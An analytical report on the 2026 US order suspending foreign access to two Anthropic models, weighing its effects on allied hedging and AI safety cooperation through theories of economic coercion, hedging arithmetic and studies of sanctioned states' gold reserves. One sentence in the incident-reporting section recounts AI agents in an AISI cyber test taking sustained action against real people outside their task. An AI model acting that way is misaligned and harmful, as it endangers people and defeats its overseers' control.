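# When Access to AI Models Is Used as a Sanction: Effects on Allies and on Safety Cooperation

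## How model access can be withdrawn, and which safety cooperation depends on it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies develop nearly all of them, most in the United States and most of the rest in China. People in other countries mostly use the American models over the internet, while the models run on computers that the developers control. The American government can therefore order a developer to stop serving foreigners. It first did so on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, including users in allied countries.

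A cut-off is the withdrawal of access to a model by order or request of the developer's home government. It may lead allied states to turn to domestic models, which they train, or at least host and control, themselves or with partner countries. That shift could affect safety cooperation, the joint work of states and companies on testing models, reporting incidents and writing common rules. Most allies are in a weak position to train their own models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. It concludes that other states can realistically control where and how a model runs, but cannot train one at the leaders' pace.

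### Who can switch off a hosted model

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and running it takes a lot of specialised computing power. The developers of most leading models keep the weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface). When a customer's program sends a request, the developer's servers check the account, screen the request, run the model and send back an answer. The weights never leave those servers, so a customer who loses access keeps only the answers already received.

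A provider can also limit access without refusing it entirely. At its launch, Fable 5 had safeguards that sent flagged requests, including some about biology and cybersecurity, to a less capable model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building AI search agents that need no outside provider, gives this example and notes that a provider can also change prices, terms of service, permitted uses and access itself.

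Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company, so either the developer or the cloud company can cut off their access. Buying this way gives little protection if the developer withdraws a model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot all lost it at once, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Governments can also put pressure on the cloud company directly. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, recounts Microsoft's promise to its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. Even so, a customer could be without service while the case ran.

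The home government acts through these companies. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the government can withdraw a hosted model by administrative order at any time, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy for the customer. Ordinary continuity planning had not covered this risk, because the supplier has not failed and cannot fix the problem. Moving the servers abroad may not help much. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June order required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, to any foreign person worldwide. On its face, that would cover a copy running in Frankfurt.

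Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes what developers lose by publishing, including the ability to monitor use, control who has access, improve safeguards for everyone and withdraw the model. These losses are permanent because copies sit on private machines. That permanence will appeal to governments that fear a cut-off but worry those that fear misuse, since training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection when people who hold the weights can often undo it easily.

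Open-weight models offer only partial protection against losing access to closed ones. AISI found in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, and AISI warned against applying this result to other abilities. Having a downloaded copy also doesn't guarantee access to later models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could restrict the next generation, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

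### Sanctions, export controls, staged releases and commercial bans

Users can lose a model, or never get it, through four kinds of measure that public debate often runs together. Three questions separate them.

| Measure | Who is the target? | What does the sender demand? | What would restore access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | A state, organisation or person whose conduct the sender wants to change | A change in that conduct | Compliance, or a negotiated deal |
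| Export control | Anyone who might turn the capability against the sender or pass it on | Usually nothing, since the aim is to deny the capability | A licence, or a finding that the risk has fallen |
| Staged release | No one in particular; the developer begins with a few chosen users | Vetting, or patience | Passing the vetting, or the next stage |
| Commercial ban | A customer or region the company does not want to serve | Payment or respect for its terms, sometimes nothing | Meeting the terms, or a change in the company's interests |

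A measure officially described as denial can also include economic coercion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the American chip rule of November 2026, does both. Its stated purpose is denial, to prevent certain foreign actors from using computing power based on US technology to threaten American security. It restricts chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, and it sets no conditions that those companies could meet to restore the supply. But it also warns third countries that if they tolerate evasion, they may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. This threat is economic coercion in the ordinary sense, because it is meant to change what other governments do.

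It can also be hard to tell whether a staged release is controlled by the company alone. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model that it published in increasingly large versions to give people time to study each one. RUSI treats Anthropic's limited release of Mythos to selected cyber defenders in 2026 as a continuation of that practice. In late June 2026, another developer released new models first to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to, and told the government which partners were participating. This looked like any other staged release from outside, but the difference is considerable for a foreign customer because the company could no longer decide alone when the next stage began.

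Export control used to concern things that cross a border. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software was not an export. The argument for controlling remote access is that an adversary can benefit from a model without holding its weights. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to produce missile guidance code. The November rule did not add controls on model access to the regulations. It also deleted the existing entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The statute behind the June letter remains, so Washington can still act by writing to individual companies.

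The only reported demand connected with the June order was that Anthropic fix a flaw in Fable's safeguards or pull the model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted soon afterwards that Commerce had not said publicly what steps would end the restriction. Allied users were bystanders. A bystander can be in a weaker position than the target of a sanction because it has no demand to comply with and can only lobby, wait, or have an alternative ready.

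### What each kind of safety cooperation needs

Shared evaluations require the most access, because testers need the model itself and more access to it than customers get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the outputs. The middle level also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and white-box access shows them all of the internals.

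Even black-box testing requires special privileges. Safeguards on the public version can hide what the model is able to do, and request limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. Testers therefore ask developers to provide a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, and to turn off their filters. This is a lot to ask of a company, especially if the tester works for a foreign government. In pre-release testing, the tester also has no ordinary account to fall back on.

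A joint evaluation in July 2026 shows how much safety testing depends on the terms of access. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading American models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. CAISI (2026) reports that the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 step 17. The two institutes ran the American models with system-level safeguards disabled. If they had used the public versions, refusals would probably have lowered the American scores and made the gap look smaller than it was. The institutes had less access to Kimi K3. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, the hosting arrangements allowed only some of the tests, and the model's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

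AISI has no legal power to compel developers to grant access and depends on their goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) emphasises. The EU's AI Office may demand information and evaluate general-purpose models under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, although RUSI finds developers reluctant to open up to a body that also regulates them. Either body could lose access if the developer's own government forbids it. Even if the EU used its statutory power, the company would face conflicting legal orders and would be likely to obey the government that can shut it down.

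Sharing methods is a less demanding form of cooperation. Several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, and they can keep using it even if they lose access to models. According to the AISI website, an international network of institutes also met in Seoul in July 2026 and worked on good evaluation practice.

Incident reporting can happen without access to the model. It requires someone who knows what went wrong, someone who can act on that information, and enough trust for the first to tell the second. Sometimes publishing an account of the incident is enough. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the new controls to help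 others doing similar work.

A flaw that attackers could exploit is harder to share because the report has to stay confidential until someone fixes the flaw, and cut-offs may add to the difficulty. According to press accounts cited by Mayer Brown, the June order resulted from an American company telling senior officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. If such a report can lead to a worldwide shutdown, developers and testers have a reason to be more careful about whom they tell, and perhaps to tell fewer people.

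Common safety rules work only if governments can enforce them on developers. A government can bind a company that has staff, assets or customers on its territory, and much of Europe's leverage over American developers comes from their wish to sell there. A cut-off closes that market suddenly, and a shift to domestic models shrinks it over years. The effect on safety rules is mixed, because a government has full authority over its domestic developers, but the same rule becomes less likely to cover every developer.

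Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a workshop held five days after the June order, raises the possibility that Washington could also offer assured access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. It names distrust of American assurances as a main obstacle.

### From a cut-off to less shared safety work

The worry about fragmentation, the division of AI supply and oversight into national or regional systems that share little, rests on a causal chain. After a cut-off, allied governments would conclude that access can be revoked and so invest in domestic models. As their users and developers moved to separate systems, the allies would share less safety work with the United States and with one another. Any link in this chain could fail even if the others hold, and testing each one requires different evidence.

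The evidence on whether the cut-off changed beliefs is mostly what officials and companies said after June 2026. The Stanford memo describes an international reaction that focused much more on an American "kill switch" than on the dangerous capabilities that had prompted the order. But it also describes sovereignty as a priority many countries already shared, so it is difficult to say how much the order added.

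Theories of economic coercion, statistical studies of financial sanctions, and the history of substitutes for SWIFT (the bank messaging cooperative), the dollar and GPS offer only analogies for whether governments that believe they could lose access will invest in alternatives. Budgets, contracts and actual use of domestic models are more direct evidence. Announcements are weaker evidence because, according to the memo, many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. Governments also want domestic models for other reasons, including local languages and control over data, so money spent after a cut-off was not necessarily spent because of it. A state can hedge, which means paying in advance for alternatives that would soften a later cut-off, by running open-weight models without training its own.

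The last link, from domestic models to less shared safety work, has the weakest support. Past cases in which states continued or stopped cooperating under financial coercion offer some guidance, but the record of AI safety cooperation since June 2026 covers only about six months. It is also debatable whether domestic models would reduce shared safety work or increase it. According to the memo, large cross-border dangers have rarely been central to debates about AI sovereignty. This suggests that governments may build their own systems without much thought for shared testing. But the spread of dangerous capabilities could also bring national interests and shared safety closer together, according to the memo.

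A cut-off can also directly take the model away from the people who test it or use it for defence, before any ally has spent anything on an alternative. AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and three days after the launch the order covered every foreign national. It also applied to cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them.

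The direct harm from withdrawing access arrives within days and can end as quickly when access returns. Domestic models that governments have paid for in response will probably outlast the dispute. The direct harm is also much easier to document, using dated records of which institute had which model and when, but researchers must still establish why an institute lacked access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* concerns a model that AISI did not get to test before release. Such a gap can result from a government's request or from the developer's own choice.

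## What theories of economic coercion predict

Most theories of economic coercion come from the study of trade, oil and banking. They help explain when a cut-off should push an ally toward a domestic model and when the ally would do better to stay with the American one, but they are not evidence of what allied governments did after June 2026.

### Hubs, and what a state needs in order to use one

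*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) begins with how networks grow. Newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to members that already have many connections. Many services also become more useful as more people join, and well-connected members learn more than the rest, which gives newcomers another reason to connect to them. Over time, most traffic runs through a few hubs. These hubs are hard to displace because a challenger must offer a better service and also get many users to switch together.

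SWIFT is one of their two main cases. In the 1970s an American bank, later renamed Citibank, was developing its own system for payment messages. European banks and some American competitors worried about depending on it, so they built SWIFT as a shared system. It carried its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year, and hardly any large bank could do without it.

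Control of a hub gives a state two powers. The panopticon effect is the power to watch what passes through the hub. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding, and SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others use of the hub. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure and itself worried about Iran's nuclear programme, barred SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks, which cut them off from the international payment system.

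A state can use these powers only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. As Farrell and Newman described the internet in 2019, the United States had the jurisdiction but only some of the necessary laws and agencies. American law let the government monitor foreigners by collecting their data from American companies. But the government had few ways to make those companies cut anyone off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better.

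The June order filled that gap for AI models. One letter under export control law was enough to take two models away from every foreign user, though the tool was crude and American users lost the models too. The panopticon effect is also possible, because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers. The government would still need legal authority to read those requests.

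Farrell and Newman call their two cases, finance and the internet, a "plausibility probe". That is a fair description, because two cases can't show how often networks develop central hubs. They chose these cases partly because many people thought of both as decentralised, which makes the hubs they found more striking. The liberal scholars they argue against, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected several hubs to coexist and imbalances to shrink over time. AI models may be following a similar pattern, since Chinese developers already offer an alternative to American models.

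Using a hub as a weapon gives others a reason to leave it. Farrell and Newman describe Beijing rethinking its reliance on foreign chips after Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers. They think change could come faster if allies defected, because Western European states control some important hubs themselves or could credibly build alternatives. Few allies could credibly build a frontier model, so their threat to leave is weaker in AI than in finance.

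In 2025, the two returned to the subject in Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*. By then, other states were using the same methods against the United States, and the weapons included technology as well as finance. After the June order, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* described access to American models as a chokepoint that one state can open or close at will, like Chinese magnets and the Strait of Hormuz.

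### Why allies give in, and when they might stop

Hubs help to explain which states can make threats. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) argues that whether the target gives in depends on both the size of the loss and the future disputes each side expects. A target that concedes today may strengthen the sender for the next dispute and teach it that threats work. Adversaries expect many more disputes, so they hold out even when their losses are large, while allies expect few and can treat a concession as a one-off.

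In an earlier game-theoretic version of the argument, Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, finds that senders are more willing to use coercion when they anticipate frequent conflict. Governments therefore often threaten adversaries but win few concessions from them, while the threats they rarely make against allies can win substantial ones.

Suppose, for example, that a sanction would do the target 100 units of harm, and that each future dispute the target expects adds 10 units to the harm of giving in now. A target that expects one more dispute will make any concession that itself does less than 90 units of harm, while a target that expects six will make only concessions that do less than 40.

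An ally that begins to expect conflict would concede less, moving from the 90 toward the 40. Washington would then get less from each threat, and it would make threats more often if it also came to expect more conflict. Both changes strengthen the ally's case for a domestic model, because the ally faces a higher chance of losing access and has less faith that a concession would settle the matter. A domestic model would also reduce the original 100, which would lower the largest concession worth making.

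Drezner's theory is about demands, and the June order made none of allied governments. They may instead have learned that Washington will cut them off even when it has no quarrel with them. An ally that draws this lesson has reason to hedge, but may still concede readily to an actual demand. The theory applies more directly to the idea, raised at the Stanford workshop in June, of trading assured access for safety commitments. An ally that trusts Washington would see this as a reasonable exchange, while one that expects further disputes would see it as the first of several concessions.

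### A model of coercion and protection

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model what target countries do before they are threatened. A hegemon (the United States in their main application) sells a financial service worldwide, and every other country also has a domestic alternative. The hegemon's service improves as more firms anywhere use it, while each domestic alternative improves only with use at home.

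Governments move first. They set taxes, subsidies and restrictions for their own firms and cannot change them later. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm an offer: meet a demand or lose the service. The demand can be for money, for a change in the services the firm buys or, in the broader version, for a political concession. A firm accepts as long as

value with the service − cost of the demand ≥ value without the service.

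The hegemon raises its demand until the firm is no better off with the service than without it, and so takes all the gains from using the better system. It also has a reason to discourage home alternatives, since it can demand more when they are weak.

A government that anticipates this cares only about how well its firms would do without the hegemon's service. Using the foreign service crowds out the home alternative and keeps it weak, so in the simplest version of the model every government bans the foreign service and subsidises its own. The ban is purely a response to coercion, but the subsidy would make sense even without a hegemon, because firms ignore the benefit that their use brings to other firms at home. The subsidy equals ξ/(1 + ξ) of the price, where ξ measures how strongly use improves the service, so it is a fifth of the price when ξ is 0.25.

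These policies fragment the world too much because no government counts the harm it does to others. When one country leaves, the hegemon's service gets a little worse for everyone who stays, which gives them less reason to remain. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Every country ends up worse off than it would be in a world with no coercion and no protection against it. They acknowledge that complete separation is an extreme result and that the general version of their model produces only a tendency toward it.

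The hegemon also loses, so it may gain by committing to limit its demands. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country's firms earn 100 with the hegemon's service. Without it, they would earn 80 if their government had built up a home alternative and 70 if it had not. An unrestrained hegemon demands 30, leaving the firms with 70, so the government prefers to ban the service and secure 80. The hegemon then gets nothing. If it could promise never to take more than 10, the country would keep the service and 90 of the earnings, and the hegemon would get 10.

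The promise works only if others believe it, and the model assumes that they do. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations can make it believable by restricting what the hegemon may do. No such restriction protects foreign users of American AI models. The June order is an example of the discretion that a binding promise would have to remove.

Clayton and colleagues also use their model to estimate how power varies with market share. They conclude that a coalition led by the United States would suffer an enormous loss of power if its share of global finance fell from 90 to 80 per cent. In their formula, when a hegemon withdraws a share ω of the foreign supply, the effective price of foreign supply rises by a factor of (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)), where σ measures how easily buyers can swap one foreign supplier for another. They set σ at 1.78 for finance and 6 for other goods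 and services. They measure power by the profits a country would lose, on a logarithmic scale. In the simplest case, with an elasticity of one between home and foreign supply, power is proportional to the logarithm of 1/(1 − ω).

| Share the hegemon controls | Rise in price of foreign finance | Rise in price of other foreign supply | Power from the sector (90% share = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47 times | 1.8 times | 130 |
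| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times | 100 |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 1.4 times | 70 |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.1 times | 30 |
| 40% | 1.9 times | 1.1 times | 22 |

The pattern holds up, since losing ten points of market share reduces the hegemon's power by 30 units at the top of the range and only 8 in the middle. Whether a 30 per cent fall is "enormous" is subjective, since a hegemon with 80 per cent of the market still has more than twice the power of one with 50 per cent.

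A second supplier of AI models can therefore matter a great deal even with a small market share, if buyers find its models a tolerable substitute. Whether they do will depend on the task. Many models can summarise a document well enough, but a security team looking for subtle software flaws may have no good replacement for the best one.

### When hedging pays

In the model just described no firm ever loses access, because every firm accepts the hegemon's terms. The June order gave allied users no terms to accept. The risk they face is closer to that of a fire or a flood, and a government can weigh it in much the same way. In the barest version, it hedges when

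*p* × *L* > *C* + *Q*.

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off and *L* is the loss it would cause. *C* is the extra yearly cost of a domestic model, and *Q* is the yearly cost of its lower quality. The figures below are hypothetical and describe a medium-sized ally.

| Case | Expected yearly loss (*p* × *L*) | Yearly cost of hedging (*C* + *Q*) | Hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 5% chance of losing €10 billion | €500m | €500m + €300m = €800m | No |
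| Chance of a cut-off doubles to 10% | €1,000m | €800m | Yes |
| Chance stays at 5%, but the loss doubles to €20 billion | €1,000m | €800m | Yes |
| Starting point, but hosting an open-weight model cuts the extra cost to €150m | €500m | €150m + €300m = €450m | Yes |
| 10% chance, but the quality cost doubles to €600m | €1,000m | €500m + €600m = €1,100m | No |

The last row shows how a widening quality gap can keep a frightened ally from leaving. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* similarly concludes, though without calculations, that American leverage will last only while the capability gap is large enough and the terms credible enough for allies to prefer staying.

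A state can also hedge partially by keeping an open-weight model ready on domestic computers while it continues to use American models. Suppose this costs €150 million a year, does not reduce quality in ordinary years, and would halve the damage from a cut-off. At a 5 per cent yearly risk, the state saves €250 million in expected losses, a net gain of €100 million. Moving all its users to the open-weight model would gain it only €50 million. The complete move becomes the better choice once the yearly risk passes 6 per cent, and below 3 per cent neither option is worth the money. Standby arrangements should therefore appear even where states perceive too little risk to justify giving up American models.

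The estimate of *p* is the least reliable number in this calculation, because a single order is little evidence of how often others will follow. Two sensible governments could put the chance at 2 per cent and 15 per cent. The inequality also counts only the average loss from a rare disaster, whereas a finance minister might reasonably pay more than €500 million a year to remove a one-in-twenty chance of losing €10 billion. It ignores bargaining as well. Clayton and colleagues argue that a good domestic alternative is useful even if access is never cut off, because it limits what the hegemon can demand.

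Sharing costs can change whether building a model is worthwhile for a whole group of states. Suppose the €500 million in the starting case consists of €400 million to develop the model, which partners can split, and €100 million to run it, which each state must pay in full. Each state also bears the full €300 million quality cost, so the annual total is €800 million for a state on its own and €480 million for each of five partners. The next example applies these costs to five states whose fears and exposure differ.

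| State | Expected yearly loss | Yearly cost to each member once this state joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | €820m | €800m |
| B | €620m | €600m |
| C | €560m | €533m |
| D | €510m | €500m |
| E | €490m | €480m |

State A finds it worth going ahead alone. That lowers the price enough for B to join, which brings in C, and so on down to E. If A's expected loss were €780 million, nobody would start, even though all five would gain by acting together. A small change in the loss one government expects can therefore lead all five to act, and a treaty among them could do the same without any change in expected losses. This kind of hedging would come in bursts, after long periods in which governments talk about domestic models but do little. A shared model would also waste less than five separate ones, although E would then have to trust A.

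### Markets adapt

Chokepoints may be easier to get around than these theories suppose. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare earth elements to Japan during a territorial dispute. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* puts China's share of the supply at over 90 per cent. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, chose the episode because it looked like a best case for an effective sanction. They followed the steps by which lost supply should have turned into political pressure, and found that market adjustments repeatedly kept Japan's costs down. They conclude that estimates of a sanction's cost are unreliable if they ignore market structure.

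The sender may even harm itself. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* combines evidence on the same Chinese restrictions with a trade model, and finds that they led to technological changes in foreign industries that use rare earths. These changes may have been strong enough to help those industries in the end.

One reply is that rare earths are a poor test of a theory about networks, because a buyer of metal can hold stocks, use less or import through a third country, while a bank cut off from payment messages can do none of these. Farrell and Newman exclude the oil market because it has too many sellers and routes to offer a single point of control. Adaptation can also be slow and incomplete. Japan got through the 2010 disruption, but in 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations still named Chinese magnets, many of which contain rare earths, as a chokepoint.

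Model access falls somewhere between metal and messages, because users cannot stockpile answers to questions they have not yet asked but can often put those questions to another model. They could also get around a selective ban by going through an intermediary in a permitted country. The June order left no such gap because the shutdown was complete. A narrower order would spare American customers but would probably be easier to evade.

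Gholz and Hughes's objection weakens the idea that cut-offs are a useful weapon more than the expectation that users will turn elsewhere, since markets adapt through users turning elsewhere. It also raises doubts about how much allies need to spend in advance. If users can find substitutes soon after a cut-off, *L* is small, and a government can reasonably wait to spend.

### How model access differs from SWIFT

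A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, but a hospital that moves to a domestic AI model loses little if other hospitals stay with an American one. Because users can leave one at a time, leaving is easier than the theory of hubs suggests, and each departure does less harm to those who remain. Leading developers still have some hold on users, because sales help pay for their next model and programmers build tools around the most widely used models.

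The cost of replication discourages allies from building domestic models. Replacing SWIFT is hard mainly because thousands of banks must be persuaded to join an alternative, whereas a frontier model requires chips, electricity and skilled people on a scale that few allies can afford. An ally would also have to spend again whenever the leading developers released a better model. These expenses keep *C* high, and *Q* rises each time the domestic developer falls behind. Since most of the leading chips are American designs, the ally would still depend on Washington for part of the supply.

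The risk is greater for AI models because of who owns them. SWIFT is a cooperative of financial institutions with its headquarters in Belgium. In 2012 both Washington and Brussels wanted Iranian banks removed from it, and Farrell and Newman doubt that either could easily have done this alone. European control gave little protection in 2018, when SWIFT removed important Iranian institutions under the threat of American sanctions despite the EU's objections. Allies lack even this limited protection when an American company owns and runs the model. Washington needs no foreign agreement to cut off access, which raises *p*, and an ally cannot protect itself by helping to run the company.

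Switching is also faster, which has mixed effects. In Clayton and colleagues' model, governments act in advance because a country cannot build a financial system in the medium run after losing access to one. A programmer can sometimes replace one AI model with another by changing a few lines of code, which favours waiting, at least for simple uses. An organisation that has tuned and tested a system of agents around one model would need much longer. If every ministry and company in a country switched in the same week, domestic data centres might not have enough capacity, so spare computing power is worth buying early even where the choice of model can wait.

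A government can copy an open-weight model today and keep it whatever Washington does, which has no equivalent in SWIFT. The short lag that AISI found on cyber tasks suggests that, for some purposes at least, an ally with such models would lose fairly little in a cut-off. Open-weight models therefore weaken both American leverage and the case for training a domestic rival. An ally that fears a cut-off should buy computing power and host open-weight models well before it tries to train its own frontier model.

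## Statistical studies of how states respond to financial sanctions

Researchers have had little time to test predictions about AI cut-offs, but governments have imposed financial sanctions for decades, and some of the responses appear in published data. A central bank's reserves are the foreign currency, foreign bonds and gold it keeps to pay for imports, support its own currency or repay foreign debts. More than half of the world's currency reserves are in dollars. Governments that issue reserve currencies can freeze other countries' reserves, as the G7 countries did with those of Russia's central bank in 2022. If coercion drives states away from a supplier, they should hold fewer dollars and use other currencies more in trade and payments.

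### What sanctioned states do with their reserves

The best-known study is *Bucking the Buck* (2023) by Daniel McDowell, a political scientist at Syracuse University. According to a review by Niazi (2024), the book argues that American financial sanctions create political risk and so provoke policies against the dollar. Political risk is the chance that a government will block the use of an asset for political reasons.

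McDowell's *Bucking the Buck* combines case studies with statistical analysis. The summary in Agenda Bookshop's listing describes clear patterns of movement away from the dollar after sanctions, and says that expected sanctions sometimes play a role too. It also distinguishes policies from their results, which matters because a government can sign an agreement to trade in another currency while its companies keep using dollars. According to the summary, some of the policies fail to reduce reliance on the dollar, but in many cases they succeed.

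This is evidence about the direction in which American adversaries respond, and McDowell's argument is about adversaries. He discusses Russia and Turkey in the Mercatus Center's interview *Dan McDowell on Bucking the Buck*, and Turkey is closer to an ally because it belongs to NATO.

Gold is easier to study than currencies because the IMF publishes each country's gold holdings but keeps most countries' currency holdings confidential. A central bank can store gold at home, where no foreign government can freeze it. Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell (2023), in *Gold as International Reserves*, used annual data on 144 economies from 1980 to 2021 to test whether sanctioned states hold more gold. They counted a state as sanctioned if it was under financial sanctions from the United States, the EU, the UK or Japan. They estimated how the share of reserves held in gold differed between sanctioned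 and other states, controlling for inflation, growth, public finances, trade, exchange rates, gold mining and the year. Few countries had complete data, so the main estimates rest on 1,293 observations, each for one country in one year.

| Who imposed the sanctions | Change in gold's share of reserves, all economies | Change, emerging and developing economies only |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | +2 percentage points | +2 points |
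| Several of the four | +4 points | +5 points |
| Only one of the four | +1 point (not statistically significant) | 0 (not statistically significant) |

Gold averaged about 15 per cent of reserves in the full data, so a rise of two percentage points is noticeable but not a large move out of foreign currencies. The sanctions variables account for only about 2 per cent of the variation that the model explains, or 6 per cent among emerging and developing economies. Domestic gold mining and the exchange rate regime matter far more in the full sample.

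Arslanalp and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why joint and unilateral sanctions differ in their effects. A state facing sanctions from one issuer can move its money into another issuer's currency, but joint sanctions make all the main currencies risky. The evidence is mixed. When the researchers measured gold in ounces instead of as a share of reserves, unilateral sanctions had the larger estimated effect across all economies, and joint sanctions had the larger effect only among emerging and developing economies.

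They also list the ten largest annual increases in any country's gold share since 2000, and note that five came in the same year as sanctions or within the next two years. The list is less impressive than that count suggests, because three of those five increases were in Belarus and only three of the five followed American or European sanctions. The other two followed Russian sanctions on Belarus and sanctions on Paraguay by its South American neighbours.

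The largest increase was in Turkey, where gold's share of reserves rose by 21 percentage points in 2020, after American sanctions in 2018 and European ones in 2019. The volume of gold rose by 29 per cent that year. That alone could have raised the share by about 6 points at most, so most of the rise must have come from a higher gold price or a fall in Turkey's other reserves. Turkish figures also include gold that commercial banks deposit at the central bank to meet its rules, so the government may not have chosen to buy all of the extra gold.

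### How much of the evidence concerns allies

Very little of this evidence concerns allies. The gold study contains no case in which any of the four issuers sanctioned an advanced economy, so it provides no estimate for countries such as Germany, Japan or South Korea. Turkey is an ally and is in the study's emerging group, but one unusual country cannot support a statistical result about allies.

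The evidence is also thin for states that are politically close to a target but not targets themselves. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, both close to Russia, have bought gold steadily since 2011 or 2012, before the sanctions over Crimea, and Kazakhstan's central bank started its programme amid worries about a weak dollar. Russia started buying in 2007 and bought faster after 2014.

| Group | Statistical evidence | What it suggests |
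|---|---|---|
| Targets of sanctions | Many countries over several decades | A modest move into gold, and policies against the dollar that sometimes work |
| States close to a target | A few purchase histories and opinion surveys | Some hedging, with sanctions as one possible motive among several |
| Allies of the sanctioning state | No separate estimate; Turkey is an exception as both ally and target | Almost nothing about a typical ally |

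Hungary, a member of both NATO and the EU, shows why an ally's gold purchases are hard to interpret. Its central bank increased its gold reserves tenfold in 2018 and tripled them in 2021, and no sanctions preceded either purchase. In 2018 the bank said gold would be a line of defence in extreme markets or a deep geopolitical crisis, and in 2021 it mentioned the pandemic, government debt and inflation. Hungary was hedging, but it is not clear that it was hedging against the United States.

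Allies have diversified in other ways. In earlier work, Arslanalp and colleagues identified 46 central banks, in both advanced and emerging economies, that had moved at least 5 per cent of their currency reserves into less traditional currencies. The corresponding list for gold has 14 countries, all emerging markets. Advanced economies are thus willing to hold less of their reserves in traditional currencies, but the count does not link their choice to sanctions.

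Even a good estimate for sanctioned allies would apply only partly to the June 2026 order. The sanctions variable in the gold study covers sanctions against the country itself, whereas most allied users of Fable 5 were bystanders. Their situation was closer to that of a bank that loses dollar services because of a dispute between Washington and a third party, which these regressions do not measure.

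### Sanctions are not random

Governments usually sanction states with which they already have a serious dispute, so unlike the groups in a randomized medical trial, sanctioned and unsanctioned states differ by more than chance. A sanctioned state might have bought gold even without sanctions because it was preparing for war, distrusted the West or had a weak currency. A regression can adjust for inflation and public debt, but hostility is much harder to adjust for.

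Lasting differences between countries cause a related problem. Arslanalp and colleagues include a term for each year but describe none for each country. If a government has always favored gold and also spends many years under sanctions, its long-standing preference can look like a response to the sanctions. Their result holds when they leave out the 14 most aggressive buyers, which is some reassurance that a few heavy buyers aren't producing it.

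Anticipation has the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. A central bank with 10 per cent of its reserves in gold might see a dispute coming, raise that share to 16 per cent before any sanctions arrive and then raise it to 18 per cent. A comparison of the years before and after the sanctions would show a rise of 2 percentage points, although the dispute led to a rise of 8. Arslanalp and colleagues got very similar results when they counted sanctions from the two preceding years, but that check addresses a delayed response, not an early one. The two errors could cancel out or one could be much larger, so the study's estimate of 2 points is better evidence that a link exists than of its size.

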